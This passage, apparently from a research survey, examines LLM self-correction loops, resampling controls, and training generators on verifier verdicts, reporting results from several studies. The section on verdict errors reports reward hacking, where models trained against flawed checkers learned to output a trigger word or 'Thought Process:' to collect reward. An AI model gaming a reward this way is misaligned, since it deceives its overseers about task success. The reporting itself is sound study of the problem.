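| Loop, exact checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Loop, exact checker, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Resampling, 15 answers, exact checker | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
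| Resampling, 25 answers, exact checker | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colorings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, compared with 21% of correct answers in the Game of 24 and 15% in Blocksworld. A loop that rejects nearly every correct coloring continues until it runs out of rounds, then returns whatever answer it has at that point.

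The exact checker removed these errors, and accuracy rose on every task. But on graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback. In the Game of 24, 15 fresh attempts scored 8 to 10 points lower than the feedback loop, a difference that could be chance with only 100 questions. With 25 attempts, they scored higher than the loop. The checker and the extra attempts therefore account for most or all of the improvement on these three tasks.

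In Blocksworld, by contrast, describing the first error raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 60% for the bare message and 68% for resampling. Even the smaller difference is about three standard errors. Stechly and colleagues did not include plain Blocksworld in their February 2024 preprint, where they concluded that the content of criticism made no difference. In the published version, they conclude only that content mattered less than earlier work had claimed.

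The bottom row of the table shows the effect of extra attempts without a checker. Choosing the most common of 15 answers was hardly better than taking one, because GPT-4 was usually wrong on these tasks and its wrong answers won the vote. Voting works better when the right answer is the most common one. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% with nine. A "debate", in which three copies of the model read each other's answers and revised their own, also used nine answers and reached 83.0%, which was better than a single answer but worse than voting.

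Researchers have to measure the score of a resampling control because they can't calculate it from the accuracy of a single answer. If every coloring problem were equally hard for GPT-4, a success rate of 16% per attempt would let it solve 93% of them within 15 attempts. It actually solved 40%, because it had little chance on many of the problems.

### Better verdicts from the same model

Changing only the verifier's prompt can greatly affect a loop's result. The original prompt for the Game of 24 asked GPT-4 for just the expression's value and a verdict. Stechly and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked it to reason step by step first. The share of correct verdicts rose from 87% to 99%, and the loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. The same kind of loop with the exact checker solved 38%.

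Self-checking failed in this task mostly because the verifier gave bad verdicts, which a better prompt largely fixed. The new prompt also made the verifier write 17 times as much text. The prompt helped much less on graph coloring, where GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct colorings and the loop solved none of the problems.

If a loop fails with one verifier prompt, the model may still be able to check its own work. Replacing the verifier with an exact checker shows how much accuracy the loop loses to wrong verdicts. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that self-correction works in tasks that can use reliable external feedback, such as an exact checker's verdicts.

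### Matching the budgets

A fair comparison gives the loop and the resampling control the same amount of computation, most simply measured in calls to the model. Huang and colleagues counted one call for the first answer and two for each round of revision, one to review the answer and one to rewrite it. Two rounds therefore take five calls, so the control should generate five fresh answers. If a verifier chooses among the fresh answers, its calls count too.

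Counting calls favors a loop whose prompt contains the whole history, because that prompt grows every round. If a question has *q* tokens, an answer *a* and a feedback message *f*, then over *n* rounds the generator reads

*nq* + (*a* + *f*) × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Suppose a question takes 200 tokens, an answer 300 and a message from an exact checker 100. Over 15 rounds, the generator reads 45,000 tokens and writes 4,500. In 15 fresh attempts, it also writes 4,500 tokens but reads only 3,000. The next table shows how many fresh attempts the loop's budget would cover if a written token costs five times as much as one read for the first time.

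| Budgets matched by | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|
| Calls | 15 |
| Price, with a 90% discount for text the model has already read | 21 |
| Price, with no discount | 39 |
| Total tokens | 99 |

The result can depend on how many fresh attempts the loop is compared with. In the Game of 24, the loop with first-error feedback beats 15 fresh attempts but loses to 25, which may well be the fairer comparison. In Blocksworld it beats both, although the money spent on the loop may buy more than 25 attempts.

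Stechly and colleagues also compared resampling with Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through partial solutions and has the model rate them. Tree of Thoughts reportedly solved 74% of the same 100 Game of 24 problems, at about the cost of 150 ordinary queries. Asking GPT-4 150 times and using the exact checker to pick out a correct answer solved 70%.

Budgets should reflect what each condition actually uses. With oracle stopping, the loop ends after one attempt on easy questions, so a limit of 15 rounds might mean an average of 6. The most informative way to present the results is to plot accuracy against the average number of tokens used, with one line for the loop and another for resampling. Readers can then compare the two at any budget.

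The comparison should also include a good single answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) benchmarks correction methods for models that rely on their own knowledge, use outside tools or are fine-tuned for correction. It reports that correction could improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that simply asking for step-by-step reasoning was competitive in both accuracy and efficiency. Models already built for reasoning gained little from correction.

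More recent evidence is more favorable to feedback. Wu and Raghunathan compared *r* rounds of revision with *r* + 1 fresh answers, using the same verifier in both conditions. From the fresh answers, they chose one that the verifier accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. Revision did better with two of their three generators, both versions of Qwen3-8B. The exception was a version trained only to get its first answer right, not to use feedback. From earlier rounds, each revision prompt includes only the latest answer and the feedback on it, so the prompts don't grow every round. Matching by the number of answers is therefore fairer here than it would be with a full history, though it still ignores the extra tokens in the revision prompts.

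### Instructions that appear only in the feedback

Feedback can also help by supplying instructions that should have been in the original prompt. Huang and colleagues found this in a task where the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly require every word to appear, but the feedback step had the model look for missing ones.

GPT-3.5 used 53.0% of the required words in its first answer to the original prompt and 61.1% after correction. Huang and colleagues then added a clear instruction to use all the words. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% in its first answer and 75.1% after correction. The better prompt needed one call, compared with seven for the correction loop.

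Before running the loop, the experimenter should copy every requirement from the verifier and revision prompts into the first prompt. If the loop no longer improves the answers, it was only making up for a poor first prompt.

### Changing only the content

To isolate the effect of the feedback's content, the experimenter varies only that content and keeps the stopping rule and the number of rounds fixed. Jiang and colleagues did this in *Feedback Friction* (June 2025) with five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked on nine sets of questions for up to ten rounds. After each wrong answer, the generator received one of three kinds of feedback: a bare message that the answer was wrong, an explanation by the generator model, or an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini. The model writing an explanation could see the correct answer, which a filter then masked in the text.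 For multiple-choice questions, the filter covered the different ways of writing the correct letter. For multiplication, it also hid the partial products, because the generator could otherwise have simply added them up.

All three conditions used oracle stopping, but the differences between them are still informative because each condition had the same label and number of attempts. The table shows how much GPT-4.1 mini's explanations added to the final score compared with the bare message. GPQA is a set of difficult four-option science questions.

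| Generator | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 points | +13.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 points | +10.6 points |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is 8 problems. But all three models improved on both sets, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

On GPQA, Maverick reached 96.5% with the explanations and 85.9% with the bare message. Both scores are below the elimination baseline, since a guesser that never repeated an option would have reached 100% by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues had worried that models might solve multiple-choice questions by elimination, but found that the models often kept returning to one or two options the feedback had already ruled out.

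The generators also fell short of the target accuracy, which a model would reach if it successfully used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall "feedback friction" and attribute it mainly to models failing to use clear feedback. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. It classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use clear feedback, depending on the question set and whether Claude used extended thinking, and most of the rest as cases of poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

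I find the shortfall more convincing than this explanation of it. A model may understand a hint and still be unable to carry out the step. For example, no model got above 20% on base-16 multiplication, and it is hard to tell from the outputs whether the models ignored the feedback or couldn't do the arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 mini hinted that wheat was the wrong crop without naming the right one. Llama 4 Scout answered "wheat" again, but the hint was rather vague.

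Part of the problem was a lack of variety in the generator's answers. Raising the sampling temperature each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers each round, discarding any the generator had already tried, and picking one of the rest at random helped more, but scores stayed below the target. Because this method draws 25 answers per round instead of one, a fair control would be resampling with the same number of answers.

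### Keeping the verdicts true

In *Feedback Friction*, the model that wrote the explanations knew the answer. An ordinary verifier doesn't know it, and its feedback may be useless even if the generator can use good feedback. To test an ordinary verifier's feedback separately from its verdicts, the experimenter can replace the verdicts with correct ones and keep the feedback.

Wu and Raghunathan tested a feedback loop with Qwen3-8B in May 2026. In every condition, they used the known correct label to judge each answer, so the loop never accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In the baseline, the model received only the sentence "Your solution appears to be incorrect." after each wrong answer. The other two conditions added written feedback, one from the untrained model and the other from a verifier they had trained to write better feedback.

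On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the untrained model's feedback than with the bare sentence. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points. The test ran 32 loops on each of about 150 such problems, so the 3.2-point difference is plausible but not very certain.

The 5.2 points are the more interesting result because accuracy had hardly improved from round to round in the ordinary loop, where the untrained verifier supplied its own verdicts. The verifier's written feedback was apparently of some use, but its bad verdicts hid this. An experimenter who ran only the ordinary loop could easily have concluded that the feedback was worthless.

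The bare sentence in this control is much shorter than real feedback, and a longer message might help simply by making the generator produce more reasoning. A stricter control would use real feedback written about a wrong answer to a different question. It would have about the same length and tone, but nothing in it would apply to the generator's answer.

### Why the studies disagree about content

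Later studies found a clear benefit from detailed feedback, but Stechly and colleagues found little on three of their four tasks. Their results suggest that much of this difference comes from the task. Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld have the same underlying rules and were tested with the same model and checker. Describing the first error added 27 points in Blocksworld and nothing in Mystery Blocksworld. The feedback was equally accurate in both, but GPT-4 could use it only when the words had their ordinary meanings.

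Feedback also differs in how much it helps the generator fix its answer. In graph coloring, the message that two connected points are both red doesn't show which one to change, and changing either may cause a conflict elsewhere. In the Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 15 gives little idea of how to reach 24. An error in one step of a plan or calculation is often easier to fix, because the generator can correct that step and continue from there.

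The sources of feedback also had different information. The exact checker reported which rules an answer broke, whereas GPT-4.1 mini was shown the solution and could explain how to reach it. Access to the solution probably accounts for some of the large gains in *Feedback Friction*, but it can't account for the 5.2 points in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, where the untrained model saw no solution.

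Newer models may be better at using feedback. Both Llama 4 models gained more than Llama 3.3 on GPQA, and Scout also did on AIME. But the age of the model can't be the main explanation, because the same version of GPT-4 benefited greatly from detailed feedback on programming tasks. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, gave it 1,140 Python problems and up to ten rounds of revision:

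| Feedback to GPT-4 | Problems solved within ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 46.0% |
| Compiler messages | 46.0% |
| Compiler messages and results of some tests | 60.3% |
| Compiler messages and results of all tests | 70.5% |
| Compiler messages and expert-style hints | 89.7% |
| Compiler messages, all tests and expert-style hints | 92.5% |

GPT-4o wrote the hints after comparing the code with a correct solution. The score counts a problem as solved if the code was right in any round, so it can't fall with more rounds, just as with oracle stopping. The results also lack a resampling condition, so the rise from 46.0% to 70.5% may come partly from extra attempts. The condition with compiler messages alone can't fill that gap, because GPT-4's code probably almost always compiled, leaving the loop with nothing to report. But both test results and expert-style hints were given for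 up to ten rounds, so the 19-point difference between them is hard to explain without the content of the feedback.

The measured effect of feedback also depends on the baseline. In Blocksworld, first-error feedback added 27 points over the bare message, 19 over 15 fresh attempts and 15 over 25 fresh attempts. *Feedback Friction* compared its explanations with the bare message, which may be a weak baseline for models that tend to repeat themselves. It also ran the Llama models at temperature zero, so their answers could change only because the history in the prompt changed. Ordinary resampling might therefore have given some of the same gain over the bare message.

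Finally, the early experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect, such as the 5-point one Wu and Raghunathan found. With 100 questions per condition, the 95% interval for the difference between 38% and 37% extends about 13 points either way, if one treats the two sets of results as independent.

The evidence suggests that the content of feedback helps when it points to a repair the generator can carry out. I expect this to be common in mathematics and programming with current models, but experimenters still have to test it on their own task.

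### Which comparison supports which claim

The comparisons below assume equal budgets and the same questions in both conditions.

| Condition | Compared with | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, label used only for scoring | First answers | The whole system should help on new questions of the same kind |
| Loop, label used only for scoring | Resampling with the same verifier, or a majority vote | The loop uses the budget better than extra attempts do |
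| Loop with oracle stopping | First answers | Very little, because the score cannot fall |
| Loop with oracle stopping | Guessing among untried options | The loop does better than elimination |
| Loop with oracle stopping | Resampling with oracle stopping | The feedback and history together help |
| Exact checker as verifier | Model as verifier, with the same form of feedback | The model's mistakes as a verifier lower the loop's accuracy |
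| True verdicts and the verifier's feedback | True verdicts and a bare "wrong" | The verifier's written feedback helps |
| True verdicts and the verifier's feedback | True verdicts and feedback on an unrelated answer | The content helps, apart from its length and tone |
| Feedback from a model that knows the answer | A bare "wrong" | The generator can use well-informed help |
| Loop with a complete first prompt | First answers to that prompt, with no label in the loop | The gain does not come from instructions missing from the first prompt |

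## Training on the verifier's verdicts in place of oracle labels

Experimenters can train the generator on the verifier's verdicts, whereas a feedback loop can improve an answer but doesn't change the generator. Training on verdicts is most useful when nobody has oracle labels for the questions. To measure how well verdicts replace oracle labels, experimenters train one copy of the model on verdicts and another on oracle labels, then compare the two on new questions.

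### From verdicts to preference pairs

Qi and colleagues used the verifier's verdicts to pair a preferred answer with a less preferred answer to the same question. For single-turn checks, they paired an accepted answer with a rejected one. For a feedback loop, they paired a rejected answer with its revision if the verifier accepted the revision. The same model served as both generator and verifier, without access to reference solutions.

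They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. For a question *q* with preferred answer y⁺ and dispreferred answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | *q*) / π₀(y⁺ | *q*)) − log(π(y⁻ | *q*) / π₀(y⁻ | *q*))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

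The loss depends on which answer the verifier preferred, whether or not that answer is correct. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one, DPO trains the model toward the mistake. When verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct, the ratio of properly ordered pairs to reversed ones is

TPR × (1 − FPR) : FPR × (1 − TPR)

The generator's accuracy cancels out of the ratio. With the rates from the single-turn check, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 for the untrained Gemma 3 4B and only 1.1 to 1 for Gemma 3 1B. It rises to 7.4 to 1 for the 4B model after one round of self-training. The other pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, so they provide no information about correctness. These ratios are rough because each rate comes from only 50 answers.

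### How much of the oracle's gain verdicts recover

Qi and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two or three people, then tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The table shows average accuracy after one round of training.

| Model | Untrained | Single-turn verdicts | Feedback loop | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
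| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The models started at different levels and had different amounts to gain, so the most useful comparison is the share of the oracle's gain that verdicts recover:

share recovered = (accuracy with verdicts − untrained accuracy) / (accuracy with oracle labels − untrained accuracy)

For the 4B model, single-turn verdicts recovered 9.7 of 15.6 points.

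| Model | Single-turn verdicts | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 87% |

Even the smallest model's 13% is a best case, because the single-turn results come from the best of four voting thresholds. At the other three, the 1B model ended up worse than with no training. At the usual threshold of 0.6, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 5.6%, which is unsurprising if nearly half of its informative pairs were reversed. The two larger models did best at the usual threshold.

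The 87% for the 12B model is less precise than it looks, because oracle labels added only 6.1 points. The loop finished 0.8 points behind training on oracle labels, a difference that could be due to chance. For the 4B model, the loop beat single-turn verdicts mainly on puzzles of the size it had trained on. On puzzles with two or three people, the loop reached 75.8% and single-turn verdicts reached 70.9%, but with six to eight people the two methods were about equal.

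Size alone does not determine how well self-training works. Training on either kind of verdict raised Qwen2.5-7B from 17.3% to 19.4%, while training on oracle labels raised it to 30.6%. The verdicts recovered only 16% of the gain from oracle labels, much less than with the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

Qi and colleagues describe the gap between self-training and oracle training as 8 to 13 points. They get this range by comparing all their self-training methods for the 4B model, including those with a single round, with the model's 53.3% after two rounds of oracle training. After one round each, the gap was 5.9 points for single-turn verdicts and 4.4 for the loop. After two rounds each, the second on puzzles with four or five people, the model reached 44.8% with verdicts and 53.3% with oracle labels, a gap of 8.5 points. Training on verdicts again achieved 62% of the gain from oracle labels.

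The experiments also suggest when to use a limited supply of labels:

| First round (2–3 people) | Second round (4–5 people) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Verdicts | 44.8% |
| Oracle labels | Verdicts | 48.0% |
| Verdicts | Oracle labels | 53.3% |
| Oracle labels | Oracle labels | 53.3% |

Using verdicts in the first round did not hurt the final result if the second round used oracle labels. The order seems to matter more than the harder puzzles in the second round, because the model also reached 53.2% when both rounds used puzzles with two or three people. Someone who has oracle labels for only one round should probably use them in the last.

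### Does the model gain new abilities?

Self-training on verdicts raised the 4B model's accuracy even on puzzles larger than any it had trained on, from 10% to 18% with six to eight people. But its pass@32, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts, hardly changed:

| Rounds of self-training | Accuracy of one answer | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% |
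| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach. Their results fit this conclusion, but pass@32 is a weak test of new ability on these puzzles. Random guessing would solve about 60% of them within 32 attempts because the small puzzles have so few possible answers. A model could therefore learn to reason better and guess less without raising its pass@32 much. Pass@32 also stayed flat on the MATH500 mathematics problems, but it started at 93.8% and had little room to rise. Qi and colleagues report no pass@32 figure for the model trained on oracle labels, and that model might have shown the same pattern.

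Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found some evidence of both sharpening and learning. Instead of using oracle labels, they rewarded an answer if it matched the most common of 16 answers from the same model. After 20 steps, training on this majority vote had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by 23.7 points, 90% of the 26.2-point gain from training on true labels. When accuracy was measured on the most common of 64 answers, training on the vote added 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9 points gained from true labels.

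Most of the improvement from voting thus came from the model giving its most common answer more consistently. But the model also learned to solve some problems it had usually got wrong. Of 66 hard test problems on which its most common answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct most common answer after training, about three times as many as fresh samples without training would produce. The model did not train on any of these problems, so it must have improved by practicing on others.

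The gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions whose answers no program can check. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but lost 0.2 on the GSM8K word problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points on the same three sets. Increasing the data to 40,000 samples helped little more and lowered Gemma's scores on some tests. They suspect that the verifier could not recognize plausible but flawed solutions. Without oracle labels for the training questions, they could not separate the effect of the verifier's errors from the effect of training on different kinds of questions.

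### Which verdict errors do the most damage

Many researchers use verdicts directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, without forming pairs. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model gives several answers to a question and those with rewards above the group's average are reinforced. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the average reward is TPR for right answers and FPR for wrong ones. As Gupta and Joshi explain, the learning signal therefore shrinks in proportion to the difference *J* = TPR − FPR. *J* is 0.10 for the untrained Gemma 3 4B and 0.44 for the self-trained one. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing about correctness, and if it is negative, training reinforces wrong answers over right ones.

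This rule assumes that errors are random, and random errors often do little harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Some models are less robust, though, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A language model acting as the judge also wrongly accepted phrases that usually open a piece of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs it judged consisted of "Thought Process:". A checker with such a flaw can still have a low FPR on ordinary answers if they rarely contain the trigger.

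Wilson and colleagues studied why some label errors matter more than others. They compared the direction in which flawed labels would change a model's weights with the direction true labels would give. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1, because the errors pushed the model in different directions on different questions and canceled out. Flipping the same share by answer length lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by length lowered it to −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the direction of true labels. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones. If a verifier favors long or confident answers on every question, its errors would be closer to the length-based ones.

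Unit tests can also accept wrong programs without ruining training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two training runs of a small code model (1.5 billion parameters) on the same 250 programming tasks, one with ordinary tests and one with stricter tests that catch more wrong programs. Both runs improved the model, and the amount of wrong code that the ordinary tests rewarded did not grow. The model apparently did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests, but a stronger model or a longer run might.

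An agreement score from a single-turn check is only a partial guide to choosing a verifier for training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. The verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Three leading models then scored the trained models in place of human experts.

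On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with these three models about equally well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) of 0.76. Yet Gemma was among the best verifiers for training, while models trained with Qwen3 8B did worse than before training. The 8B model was in effect judging itself. Across all three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best verifier tested, for about 1% of the cost of grading with the three leading models. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat the training runs under controlled conditions, so the smaller differences between verifiers could be due to chance.

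Some of the verifiers in this study were far larger than the models being trained, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Wilson and colleagues also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether the high share that Gemma 3 12B recovered would hold for larger models.

### Using reference solutions to train the verifier

If reference solutions are available for some questions, they can also be used to improve the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan start from the observation that a model often finds the flaw in an answer when it can compare the answer with a correct solution. They therefore run the same model under two prompts. The teacher sees the question *q*, the answer *y* and the reference solution *s*, while the student sees only the question and the answer. Training makes the student's verdict and written feedback resemble the teacher's:

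loss = E[D(V(· | *q*, *y*) ‖ V*(· | *q*, *y*, *s*))] + λ × L

V is the student, V* is the teacher, and D measures how much their probabilities for the next words differ. L is a reinforcement learning loss that rewards the student for verdicts that match the oracle label, and λ is its weight. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

The student learns from feedback it wrote itself, with the teacher's probabilities as the target at each point. Ordinary training on feedback written by the teacher did not help. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student never learned to continue from its own wording, as it must in use. Training on verdicts alone helped a little, which suggests that most of the benefit came from learning to locate the error.

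The table shows accuracy after up to 20 rounds of feedback, with Qwen3-8B as the generator. As before, the hard questions are those it had rarely solved, and the hardest are those it had never solved. For comparison, the bottom row gives the accuracy of a single answer from a model four times as large.

| | Hard mathematics | Hardest mathematics | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
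| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 20.6% | – | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with trained verifier | 27.4% | 5.5% | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, one answer | 17.8% | 2.7% | 25.1% | 8.9% |

On the hardest science questions, the trained verifier raised accuracy fourteenfold from the 1.5% without verification. In mathematics, accuracy rose by about a third on the hard problems and roughly doubled on the hardest. The comparison with Qwen3-32B is unequal because the smaller model could revise its answer up to 20 times. Still, a model can learn to give useful feedback on questions it can't solve.

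The verifier can also be smaller than the generator. With the same training, a 4B verifier brought the 8B generator to 26.4% on hard mathematics, almost as high as the 8B verifier did. With a trained 1.7B verifier, the generator reached 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8B verifier. Since the verifier runs in every round, using a smaller one could save a lot of computation.

### Keeping the reward tied to true labels

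Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside the loop, keeping the verifier fixed. The verifier's verdicts and feedback on each answer affected which answers the generator tried, but the generator earned a reward only if its final answer was correct according to an oracle label.

The generator had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning before it was trained in the loop. Training in the loop raised the accuracy of its first answers, before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. More ordinary training did not improve accuracy. With the trained verifier and 20 rounds of feedback, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the generator that had only the longer ordinary training.

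Most of the gain in first answers did not require a trained verifier. The next table pools the hard and hardest problems.

| Generator training | First answer | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Using its own feedback and no reference solutions, the generator achieved 81% of the larger improvement in first answers. This is higher than any share Gemma 3 4B recovered, but the figures measure different things. Gemma's verdicts replaced the oracle labels, whereas here the model replaced only the source of feedback, and the reward still depended on the correct final answer.

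In programming, a computer can run both the program and the tests. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it, read the results and try again. During training, the system ran a test on the model's program only if a known correct program had passed that test. The model earned rewards for its final program's success on the official tests, for improving between attempts, and for writing tests that the known correct program passed.

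A trivial test could earn this last reward without catching any mistakes, so *ReVeal* also credits each round of testing with the improvement in the next program. The rewards for tests never count toward the program that came before them, so the model can't gain by writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

After training, the model had to rely on its own tests. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, it solved 34.8% on the first attempt and 38.7% after 25 rounds, although it had trained with at most three. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 32.8%. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, *ReVeal* solved 33.6%, compared with 21.0%. Revision corrected 15.7% of the wrong programs on CodeContests and broke none of the correct ones.

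Jin and colleagues also found that *ReVeal* had higher pass@k than the original model for every *k* up to 128, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had no advantage from about *k* = 32 onward. They take this as evidence of new ability. It is better evidence than a rise in single-answer accuracy, but each *ReVeal* attempt could include up to ten rounds of testing and revision, so some of the advantage may come from these extra tries.

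Feedback can also help when a model gets every answer to a question wrong. All the rewards are then equal, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o explained the failures and the model tried again, for up to two more rounds. A check of the final answer still decided every reward. If only some of the new answers were right, training continued with GRPO. If all were right, the method paired them with the earlier wrong answers and used a loss similar to DPO's.

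Qwen3-4B's average score on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions rose from 50.3% to 61.2% with GRPO and to 68.4% with *MulFeRL*. The scores are for single answers, without feedback at test time. Both methods trained for 400 steps, but *MulFeRL*'s extra attempts used more computation per step, so the comparison favors it somewhat.

When the original Qwen3-4B wrote the feedback instead of GPT-4o, the average was 65.6%, which kept 62% of the improvement over GRPO. Poor feedback in this method can waste attempts, but it cannot by itself cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.
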